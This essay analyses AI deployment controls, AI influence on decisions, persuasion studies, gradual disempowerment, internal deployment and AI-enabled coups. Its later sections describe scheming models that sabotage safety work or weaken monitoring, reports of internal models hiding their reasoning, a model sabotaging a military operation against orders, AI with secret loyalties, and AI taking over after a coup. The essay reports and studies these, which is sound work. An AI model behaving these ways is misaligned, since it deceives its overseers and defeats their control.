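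Some of the tests may need to be secret, since attackers could learn from them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed a secret framework, and the secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had seen the framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published.

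The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, for example to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and a board committee would review the findings and make sure that problems were fixed.

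Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A developer could meet every commitment and still sell as much AI work as customers wanted to buy.

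Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But Baker Botts wrote at the end of October that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. It was relying more on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a new Super Intelligence Force was studying how liability law could apply to them. Trump announced the force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report.

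The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre gets $10 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every five hours in the first half of 2026. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, has far more resources, but its tests are classified.

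On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord was now more specific than in September, but the companies still chose their own auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

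### What happened to use

The best-documented case of harm to a customer is that of Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada. It sued the government in June, alleging that losing Fable 5 had significantly affected its business. A ruling for Legion could make it harder for the government to repeat the June order, but a court might find little left to decide now that the controls are no longer in force.

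Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, but did not say in either of its statements how many moved to its older models or to a rival. The effect on total use was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few firms could have rebuilt their work around it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. If the ban had lasted longer and the government had also withheld newer models, the effect would have grown as those models improved further on Opus 4.8.

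Anthropic's revenue doesn't show lasting damage. Judging by its prospectus, the company took in roughly as much in the third quarter as in the first half of the year. That doesn't rule out a loss, because revenue might have grown faster without the order. A better test would compare daily use of Fable 5, older Claude models and rival models before, during and after the shutdown.

The bigger loss for foreign customers may have been confidence that they would keep their access. The overview on Mondaq warns businesses outside the United States that they could suddenly lose tools they depend on. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. If it can verify that information, a future order could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access. Such an order would do less harm to the US economy, which might make the government more willing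 to issue it.

Some foreign firms could avoid this risk by choosing Chinese models. On 17 July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules if the United States got bogged down.

### Why stopping a model was easy

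Lutnick could stop Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled, knew it was subject to US law and had a lot to lose by disobeying. The same letter would have achieved much less against an open-weight model that thousands of firms had already downloaded, or against a Chinese developer. It also wouldn't have prevented July's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI was using internally.

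The episode is weaker evidence about how long a government could keep a valuable model off the market. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the government removed them after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and promised closer cooperation. The government may have been able to keep them in place much longer, but it didn't try to. It also didn't face the much stronger opposition that employers might mount against a lasting ban on cheaper AI work.

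China might eventually impose similar restrictions. A column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss limiting exports of their best models. If both countries did this, an Indian bank could lose access to the best closed models from both, though it could keep any open weights it had already downloaded. American and Chinese banks could still use their own countries' models to replace staff.

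## How widely deployed AI could influence decisions

A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI gains power, because it can change its lending policy overnight and apply it to every applicant. But the AI may also have tendencies that nobody at the bank asked for, such as being wary of self-employed applicants. AI influence means the effect of a system's own tendencies on outcomes, as distinct from the power its owners or users gain by directing it.

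Swapping the model while keeping the same instructions would separate the model's influence from the bank's. If the bank's model approves 6,200 of 10,000 applications and another developer's model would approve 6,000 under the same instructions, the difference of 200 loans comes from the models' dispositions. If the bank then tells its own model to be stricter and approvals fall to 4,500, the bank is responsible for the drop of 1,700.

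The developer may have power too. If it trained the model to treat self-employed people as riskier borrowers, perhaps to avoid complaints about bad loans, it affects applicants it will never hear of. If the model picked this up by accident from its training data, those applicants still don't get their loans, even though nobody chose that outcome.

### Routes to influence

AI can influence outcomes by doing the work, since instructions seldom settle every detail. A programmer who asks for a payment page may not specify how to store customer data. The AI picks a method, and if the page works, people may never review that choice. This influence grows as AI does more work, even if a person formally approves all of it.

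An AI adviser affects which options a decision-maker considers, even though it has no authority. A minister who asks it for three ways to build more housing may never learn about a fourth. Advice takes very little compute, so AI could advise most of a country's senior officials long before there were enough chips to replace their staff.

AI with delegated authority also has to act in situations its instructions don't cover. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, imagine an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and notices someone ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to one address. The buyer belongs to a doomsday cult and wants to make a biological weapon. An AI trained only to do its job would ship the orders, while one trained to be a good citizen might alert the authorities.

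Finally, institutions can come to depend on AI instead of people, which can change who has power even if the AI has no leanings of its own. A tax office that needs 5,000 clerks has to keep them reasonably content because they could strike, but it can ignore them if AI does their work.

### The argument that AI character matters

MacAskill and Davidson work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They define an AI's character as the stable dispositions, such as how honest, obedient or cooperative it is, that shape how it handles ethically significant situations. Under this definition, a character need not resemble a human's, so a system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character, as does a group of systems that work together as one.

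They expect AI to become involved in almost all of the world's most important decisions by advising political leaders, drafting laws and running whole organisations, possibly including armies. If so, its character will affect whether leaders hear objections to reckless plans and whether someone who attempts a coup gets help.

Two historical examples show how much can depend on the character of one person or a few. In 1983, a satellite system told the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report the warning, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm and didn't. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union ordered a special forces unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. An AI in either position might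 have followed its instructions.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill distinguished rare decisions with very high stakes from common ones with medium stakes. The common ones include how to vote and what to do about an ethical dilemma. Millions of people may ask AI about these, and the answers might together matter a lot to society even though no single one does. He also agreed with his interviewer that only a few people at the leading companies are mainly responsible for what their models are like.

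MacAskill and Davidson don't claim that an AI should always follow its conscience, and they describe how both disobedience and obedience can lead to failure. In one scenario, a model with admirable values sabotages a military operation it considers unjust. The president then accuses its developer of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that just follows instructions. In another, a general orders an AI to build a regiment that is loyal only to him. The AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating systems that don't, so it helps him.

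They also think an AI system's character could affect whether it tries to seize power itself. For example, a system that prefers a small, guaranteed gain to a gamble on a large one might make a deal with people instead.

### How much room is left for character

MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that today's choices about AI character will make little difference because competition and human instructions will override them. If customers dislike a model that refuses requests, its developer will make it more compliant or lose those customers. Developers may also let each customer adjust the model's character, and then customers' preferences will matter more than the developer's.

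In many jobs, the instructions also leave an AI little discretion. An AI adding up a column of figures can only get the total right or wrong. A user determined to do something unethical can ignore the AI's objections, split the job into parts that look harmless, or retrain the model if its weights are open. The leaders of an AI company might ask their model how much compute to spend on safety research, but would probably decide mainly based on their own priorities and the market.

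MacAskill and Davidson give four replies. First, the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably. People also often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to choose between two candidates might be happy with a list of policies, a set of questions about their values or a plain recommendation.

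They also argue that some changes could do a lot of good at almost no cost. Constitutional crises are so rare that hardly any customers will choose a model for how it behaves in one. A developer could therefore train its model to behave well in a crisis without losing sales.

Early choices may also be hard to reverse, because people may come to expect the kind of AI they are used to, and because each generation of models will help build the next. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be appalled by a model that helps with anything legal, while a model with scruples may seem broken to people used to AI as a pure instrument.

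The last reply is that the United States won't accept AI that would help overthrow its government, and China's leaders will feel the same about theirs. Once AI is powerful enough to make this a realistic worry, both governments will make demands, perhaps in a hurry and with threats. MacAskill and Davidson would rather have developers and governments agree in advance on rules that most of those with power can accept, and then verify that the models follow them.

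Only some of these replies depend on wide deployment. The one about public expectations clearly does, since people can't get used to systems they never meet, but models can shape their successors through internal use alone. The reply about rare crises depends on how many AI systems are in sensitive positions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of facing a decision like Petrov's, a hundred systems would face one about every 10,000 years, and a million systems about every year. However, a single system in nuclear command might be enough for AI to face such a decision.

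When AI is widely deployed, competition among many suppliers leaves each developer less freedom, which counts against the claim that the constraints are loose. But whatever freedom remains affects far more decisions. The reply about governments depends least on deployment, because a government may fear a rival's AI before the rival uses it.

The objection seems right about most routine work, where people can check the answer, but weaker for advice and for situations nobody foresaw. How much difference character makes in practice is still an open question, and depends partly on how many decisions it influences in the same direction.

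### Why one model's mistakes add up

Suppose people ask one AI model for advice on 100 million decisions a year, such as whether to see a doctor or take out a loan. If the advice changes only 0.5% of those decisions, always towards the more cautious option, that is still 500,000 decisions a year.

Suppose human advisers also change 500,000 decisions, but each adviser errs independently and is as likely to be too bold as too cautious. The errors would almost cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 700 decisions, the square root of 500,000. This wouldn't help the people who got bad advice, but a clinic or a bank would hardly notice any change in demand.

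Human errors aren't fully independent, because advisers go to the same universities and read the same newspapers. If 55% of their errors were on the cautious side, the imbalance would be 50,000. That is a tenth of the AI's effect, but about 70 times the figure for independent errors.

Shared models can also remove second chances. If five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If all five use the same model in the same way, one in ten is.

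Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Buying from different software companies may not help if they all build on the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that a shared base model can spread its biases to every application built on it.

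Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem either. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is worth about as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth only about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone.

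Agreement between models isn't always a sign of monoculture, though. Two independent models that each answer 95% of easy questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong about 90% of the time. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Firms also give their models different instructions and data, which should make errors less alike than they are in an experiment with identical agents.

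### What experiments have found about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

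| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Those limits reduced the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Without them, it wrote almost 300 words at once.

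The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at telling when a persuader had made things up, so an AI that fluently makes things up may persuade about as well as one that doesn't.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that canvassers from a fundraising firm achieved. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

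These results mainly concern the power users gain, because the researchers told the AI what to argue for. A campaign could use the same ability to win votes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could also gain power by deciding which positions their models will defend. Neither case requires the AI to have any leaning of its own.

### When AI gives advice without being told what to promote

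*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) comes closer to testing an AI's own dispositions. Some of the 572 participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some talked to ChatGPT, some to another person and some to nobody. The researchers told the AI to expect a request for advice, but did not tell it what to recommend.

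People found the AI's advice more convincing and trustworthy than human advice, but it had no detectable effect on how much they gave to charity. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested a donation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did.

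So the model's apparent generosity mostly disappeared when it had a person to accommodate. This supports the objection that users constrain an AI's character. But accommodating people is also a disposition, and 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones. An adviser that agrees with everyone might make people more confident in their mistakes, even though it wouldn't push society in one direction.

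Which model people consult may have little effect on how closely they follow its advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension-choice experiment with 400 participants. How closely they followed the AI's recommendation didn't detectably depend on which of two models they consulted or on whether it gave its reasons.

Experiments of this size can't rule out the small shifts in the hypothetical case above. The figures from Maier and colleagues are compatible with AI advice reducing donations by about £10 or increasing them by about £1, compared with no advice. Researchers would need around 300,000 people to reliably detect a half-percentage-point shift in a choice that otherwise splits evenly.

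*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found an effect in ordinary life. The month-long experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor, and 17% of those patients used it. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics.

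Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Among those offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. The effects were concentrated among patients whose doctors described themselves as open to patients' views.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's leaning to developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer might be blamed for recommending the wrong drug, but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test. This is plausible, but the experiment compares a chatbot with no chatbot, so some of the effect could come from patients arriving better informed rather than from the chatbot's leaning. Researchers could separate these two causes by offering a third group a chatbot that is equally knowledgeable but less wary of drugs.

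It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Doctors often prescribe too many antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

The doctors didn't change how they treated patients without the chatbot, and differences in their practice disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. A hospital might behave very differently if every patient used the chatbot for ten years, managers cut staff because of it, and the health ministry used the same model to write its guidelines. An experiment on individual patients can't measure these changes, because the institution around them stays the same. Researchers could in principle assign AI to some hospitals and not others, but they can't do that with national governments.

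### Gradual disempowerment

The main argument about whole institutions, made by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. If AI replaces that work, the systems may gradually stop serving people, even if each AI does what it is told.

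Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to produce those things. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If wages disappeared and owners didn't share their profits, firms would have less reason to produce what most people need. Workers would also lose the ability to strike, or to refuse jobs in industries they consider harmful.

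Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need has encouraged states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd. Soviet commanders, for example, refused to storm Yeltsin's building. An automated police force might not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it started.

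Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it would tend to die out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for people.

A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy food, but they depend on the government for that income, and the government no longer needs to tax their work. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying for rules that favour more automation.

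*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that competition could favour people who rely on AI day to day if they are more efficient than people working alone, even when their work departs from human values.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. If people's income doubles from 80 to 160 while total income grows from 100 to 1,600, their share falls from 80% to 10%. In the absolute case, people can't secure what they need. If AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until basic necessities cost 200, people with an income of 160 are worse off than they were with 80. Restrepo's guarantee that total wages won't fall doesn't rule this out, because Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

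### The intelligence curse

A related argument, the intelligence curse, concerns the incentives of people who already have power. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with plenty of oil or minerals to do worse than countries without them. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools. If AI earned most of the money, governments and companies everywhere might lose their reason to invest in people.

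Oil states have differed widely, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Resource income evidently doesn't determine how a government treats its people, and the institutions in place before the money arrives may matter a lot.

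But none of these countries shows what happens when a government hardly needs people. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and doctors, and most Norwegian adults work. The comparison may therefore understate the danger from AI that could do those jobs too.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson, MacAskill's co-author, criticises the idea of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions either require misaligned AI (systems with aims their owners don't want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power to AI that does what its owners want is ten times less likely.

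His economic argument is that AI doesn't own anything by default. If wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the companies, chips and land, and they could have AI invest their money. Even if AI systems were allowed to earn wages, developers could make so many copies that wages fell to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

People with money would also remain the main audience for culture, even if AI produced nearly all of it, and they could stop paying for things that harmed them. As for the state, he doesn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the big AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. These leaders are few enough that they might well be able to coordinate.

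Defenders of the argument reply that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no real say in how the government spends it. AI in a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's, and the minister would just sign the papers. Property also depends on a state willing to protect it. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, someone who lives only on investments has no wage to fall back on.

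Defenders also doubt that consumers can keep culture in check, because culture shapes what consumers want. Leaders might also knowingly give up control of the future, for instance by accepting a century of wealth in return for leaving AI in charge afterwards.

The example of the king supports the idea of gradual disempowerment less than it seems to. English kings lost their power partly through quiet administrative change, but Parliament also fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed. If AI-run institutions took power in a similar way, it would look more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

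A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* identifies what may be the main disagreement, which is whether people would still lose power if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them. Davidson argues that they wouldn't. His case is fairly strong for people who own a lot or run a government, but much weaker for people with no savings whose only remaining influence is their vote. He accepts that most people could lose power to a small elite through ordinary competition, without anyone planning it.

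It may make little difference to that person whether a few owners or a self-serving bureaucracy of AI systems makes the decisions. But the two problems need different remedies, because giving everyone shares in AI companies won't stop a misaligned system, and changing an AI's character won't spread ownership more widely.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so a trustworthy AI might do more for them than they could do for themselves. He also thinks people could respond to problems as they appear, with AI's help, because the process would be gradual. To do so, they would have to notice the problems in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but a manager who approves 150 AI recommendations a day will appear in the company's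 records as having made 150 decisions.

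## What influence remains when deployment is restricted

Strong control over deployment would reduce some kinds of AI influence in proportion to use. If a model's advice shifts 0.5% of 100 million decisions a year towards caution, and a law cuts the model's use by 95%, the advice shifts 25,000 decisions a year instead of 500,000. If banks kept human loan officers, they would also be less likely to all reject the same good applicant.

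Institutions would also depend less on AI if deployment were restricted. If a tax office is allowed to give AI only a fifth of its clerks' work, a strike by the clerks would still stop most of that work. A hospital that still employs radiologists can stop using a faulty model the same afternoon, which is much harder for a hospital that let them go years ago.

How much bargaining power workers keep depends partly on how long everyone expects the control to last. An employer who thinks the law will lapse next year can refuse a pay rise and wait, but one who expects it to last twenty years will probably have to negotiate.

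A law could amount to strong control and still leave AI to its developer, the armed forces and a few approved customers.

### Use behind closed doors

Existing rules often require companies to disclose very little about AI systems they use internally, and most obligations begin when a company releases a system to others, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

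Developers may have good reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so automating their work could eventually be worth more than selling licences. Rivals also can't use or learn from a system they can't access. Even in ordinary times, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and the company's Voice Engine for more than a year.

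An internal system may have weaker safeguards than a public one. For example, researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. A system that helps build its successor also needs computing power and access to the company's code, and it might be able to change the software that trains or monitors other models. This part of Stix and colleagues' account is speculative, because they had no public evidence of what permissions developers gave their systems.

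In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones altogether (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

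### How much AI does inside its developer

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on internal use. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the company's engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. In September, Anthropic also said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported all these figures itself and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led.

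Writing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times. If an engineer spends half the day coding and the other half deciding what to test and reading the results, even instant coding can only double their output, as long as each piece of code needs the same amount of that other work as before. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research has become, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An eightfold increase in code suggests that engineers now use much more code for each hour of thought. They may be running more useful experiments, or much of the extra code may be worth little.

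METR also examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain too. Taken literally, these estimates mean that Anthropic made 24 months of progress in 12, and that AI accounted for nearly 10 of the extra 12 months.

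METR measured progress mainly on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

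METR's estimate is independent, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That's a sensible reason, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

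Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. The models therefore seem to do much of their work inside Anthropic with limited authority. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

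### How AI can have large effects without customers

Stix and colleagues illustrate how internal use could speed up development. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 3-fold each year, and imagine an AI researcher that raises this to 9-fold. The time t, in years, that the developer then needs for a year's worth of the old progress is given by

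9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

After two years, its algorithms would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 9 times. The gap would be larger if each new model sped up the research further. Because the gains come from software, outsiders might see no new data centres or chip orders to alert them.

Apart from the developer's power, an internal model that never has customers also has influence of its own if its dispositions affect the choices it makes while building its successor. For example, it might write the tests used to reward the next model during training, and slightly favour cautious answers in them. If the company later releases the next model to 100 million people, the older model's caution reaches all of them.

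An AI system might also do this deliberately. Stix and colleagues worry about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. A scheming system that worked on AI research could sabotage safety experiments or weaken the monitoring software, then gain more access as its other work impressed the staff. According to Mills's sources, some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it. That would make them harder to monitor, but it falls well short of showing that any model has a long-term plan.

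Internal research could have its own limits, such as too little compute for experiments. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident.

A developer that can't sell AI also loses the revenue that pays for its chips. Anthropic's cash, for example, would cover its computing commitments for less than two years. A lasting ban on sales would therefore slow internal research too, unless investors or a government replaced that revenue.

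### Exclusive access and coups

If very few people have access to highly capable AI, they might use it to take over a country. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could happen even in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt it.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that a coup normally needs their help too. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development, persuasion and cyberattacks could replace much of this help. The paper describes three ways this could make a coup easier. An institution's AI workforce might be loyal only to its leader, or its AI systems might have secret loyalties that inspectors can't easily find. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most dangerous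 capabilities, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

Exclusive access can arise when one AI project gets far ahead of the others, or when a few people in the leading project keep its best system from their colleagues. If a company's AI did the work of a million experts, an executive who secretly directed 1% of that work would have the equivalent of 10,000 experts and wouldn't have to persuade any of them. A plot that involved 10,000 human employees would almost certainly leak.

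Restricting deployment could make such a coup harder or easier. If the police, the army and the ministries don't use AI, a plotter still needs human soldiers and officials. But courts, journalists and rival companies would also lack AI of similar ability, which might have helped them discover or resist the plot. A military exemption seems especially risky, because it gives AI to the institution that could most help a coup while keeping it from many people who might oppose one.

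The argument assumes systems that outperform top experts in several fields, which is more than human-level AI as defined here. The plotters also have to turn their advantage into physical control. Until they have large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons, they need people to guard buildings and arrest opponents, so even a brilliant plan may fail if the police refuse to take part.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to hand the power over, and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the system has its own aims, the coup may put the system in control instead of the person who started it.

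Exclusive access can also create danger between countries. In another scenario from MacAskill and Davidson, one country is six months ahead in AI, and its rival can't tell whether the leading country's systems would obey an order to depose the rival's government. The rival threatens to attack the leading country's data centres. In another version, the two countries have agreed on how their systems must behave and can verify that they comply, so the rival has less to fear.

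### Would wider access be safer?

Giving everyone the same AI would end exclusive access, but it would also give terrorists access. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes as urgent the risk that non-state groups will use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards it examines include monitoring use and controlling access, but developers can't do either once people run their own copies of a model.

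The choice between open release and restricted access depends on how many people could do serious harm under each and how likely each person is to do it. To use invented figures, suppose an open release would give 100 dangerous people access, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If only five people control the model, and each has a 2% chance of using it to seize power, the chance that at least one does is also about 10%.

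If defenders with the same AI could stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk from open release would fall to about 1%. That might be realistic for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix, but it seems much less likely for a new pathogen, because vaccines take longer to make and distribute. If instead outside inspectors could stop nine in ten takeovers, exclusive access would have a risk of 1%. Exclusive access is more dangerous when the group that has it holds a large lead, because a group only four months ahead has little time to use its advantage.

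There are options between open release and total secrecy. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share frontier systems with several stakeholders and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take control of frontier AI for national security, and argues for security measures that distribute some of the power. He also expects that, unless someone intervenes, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today. If he is right, a lockdown would concentrate power immediately but only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

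In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that developers should only be allowed to use publicly released models for their own AI research. Brinton calculates from METR's chart that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index from late February to late September. For comparison, open models trail closed ones by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, though the two indices may not be on the same scale.

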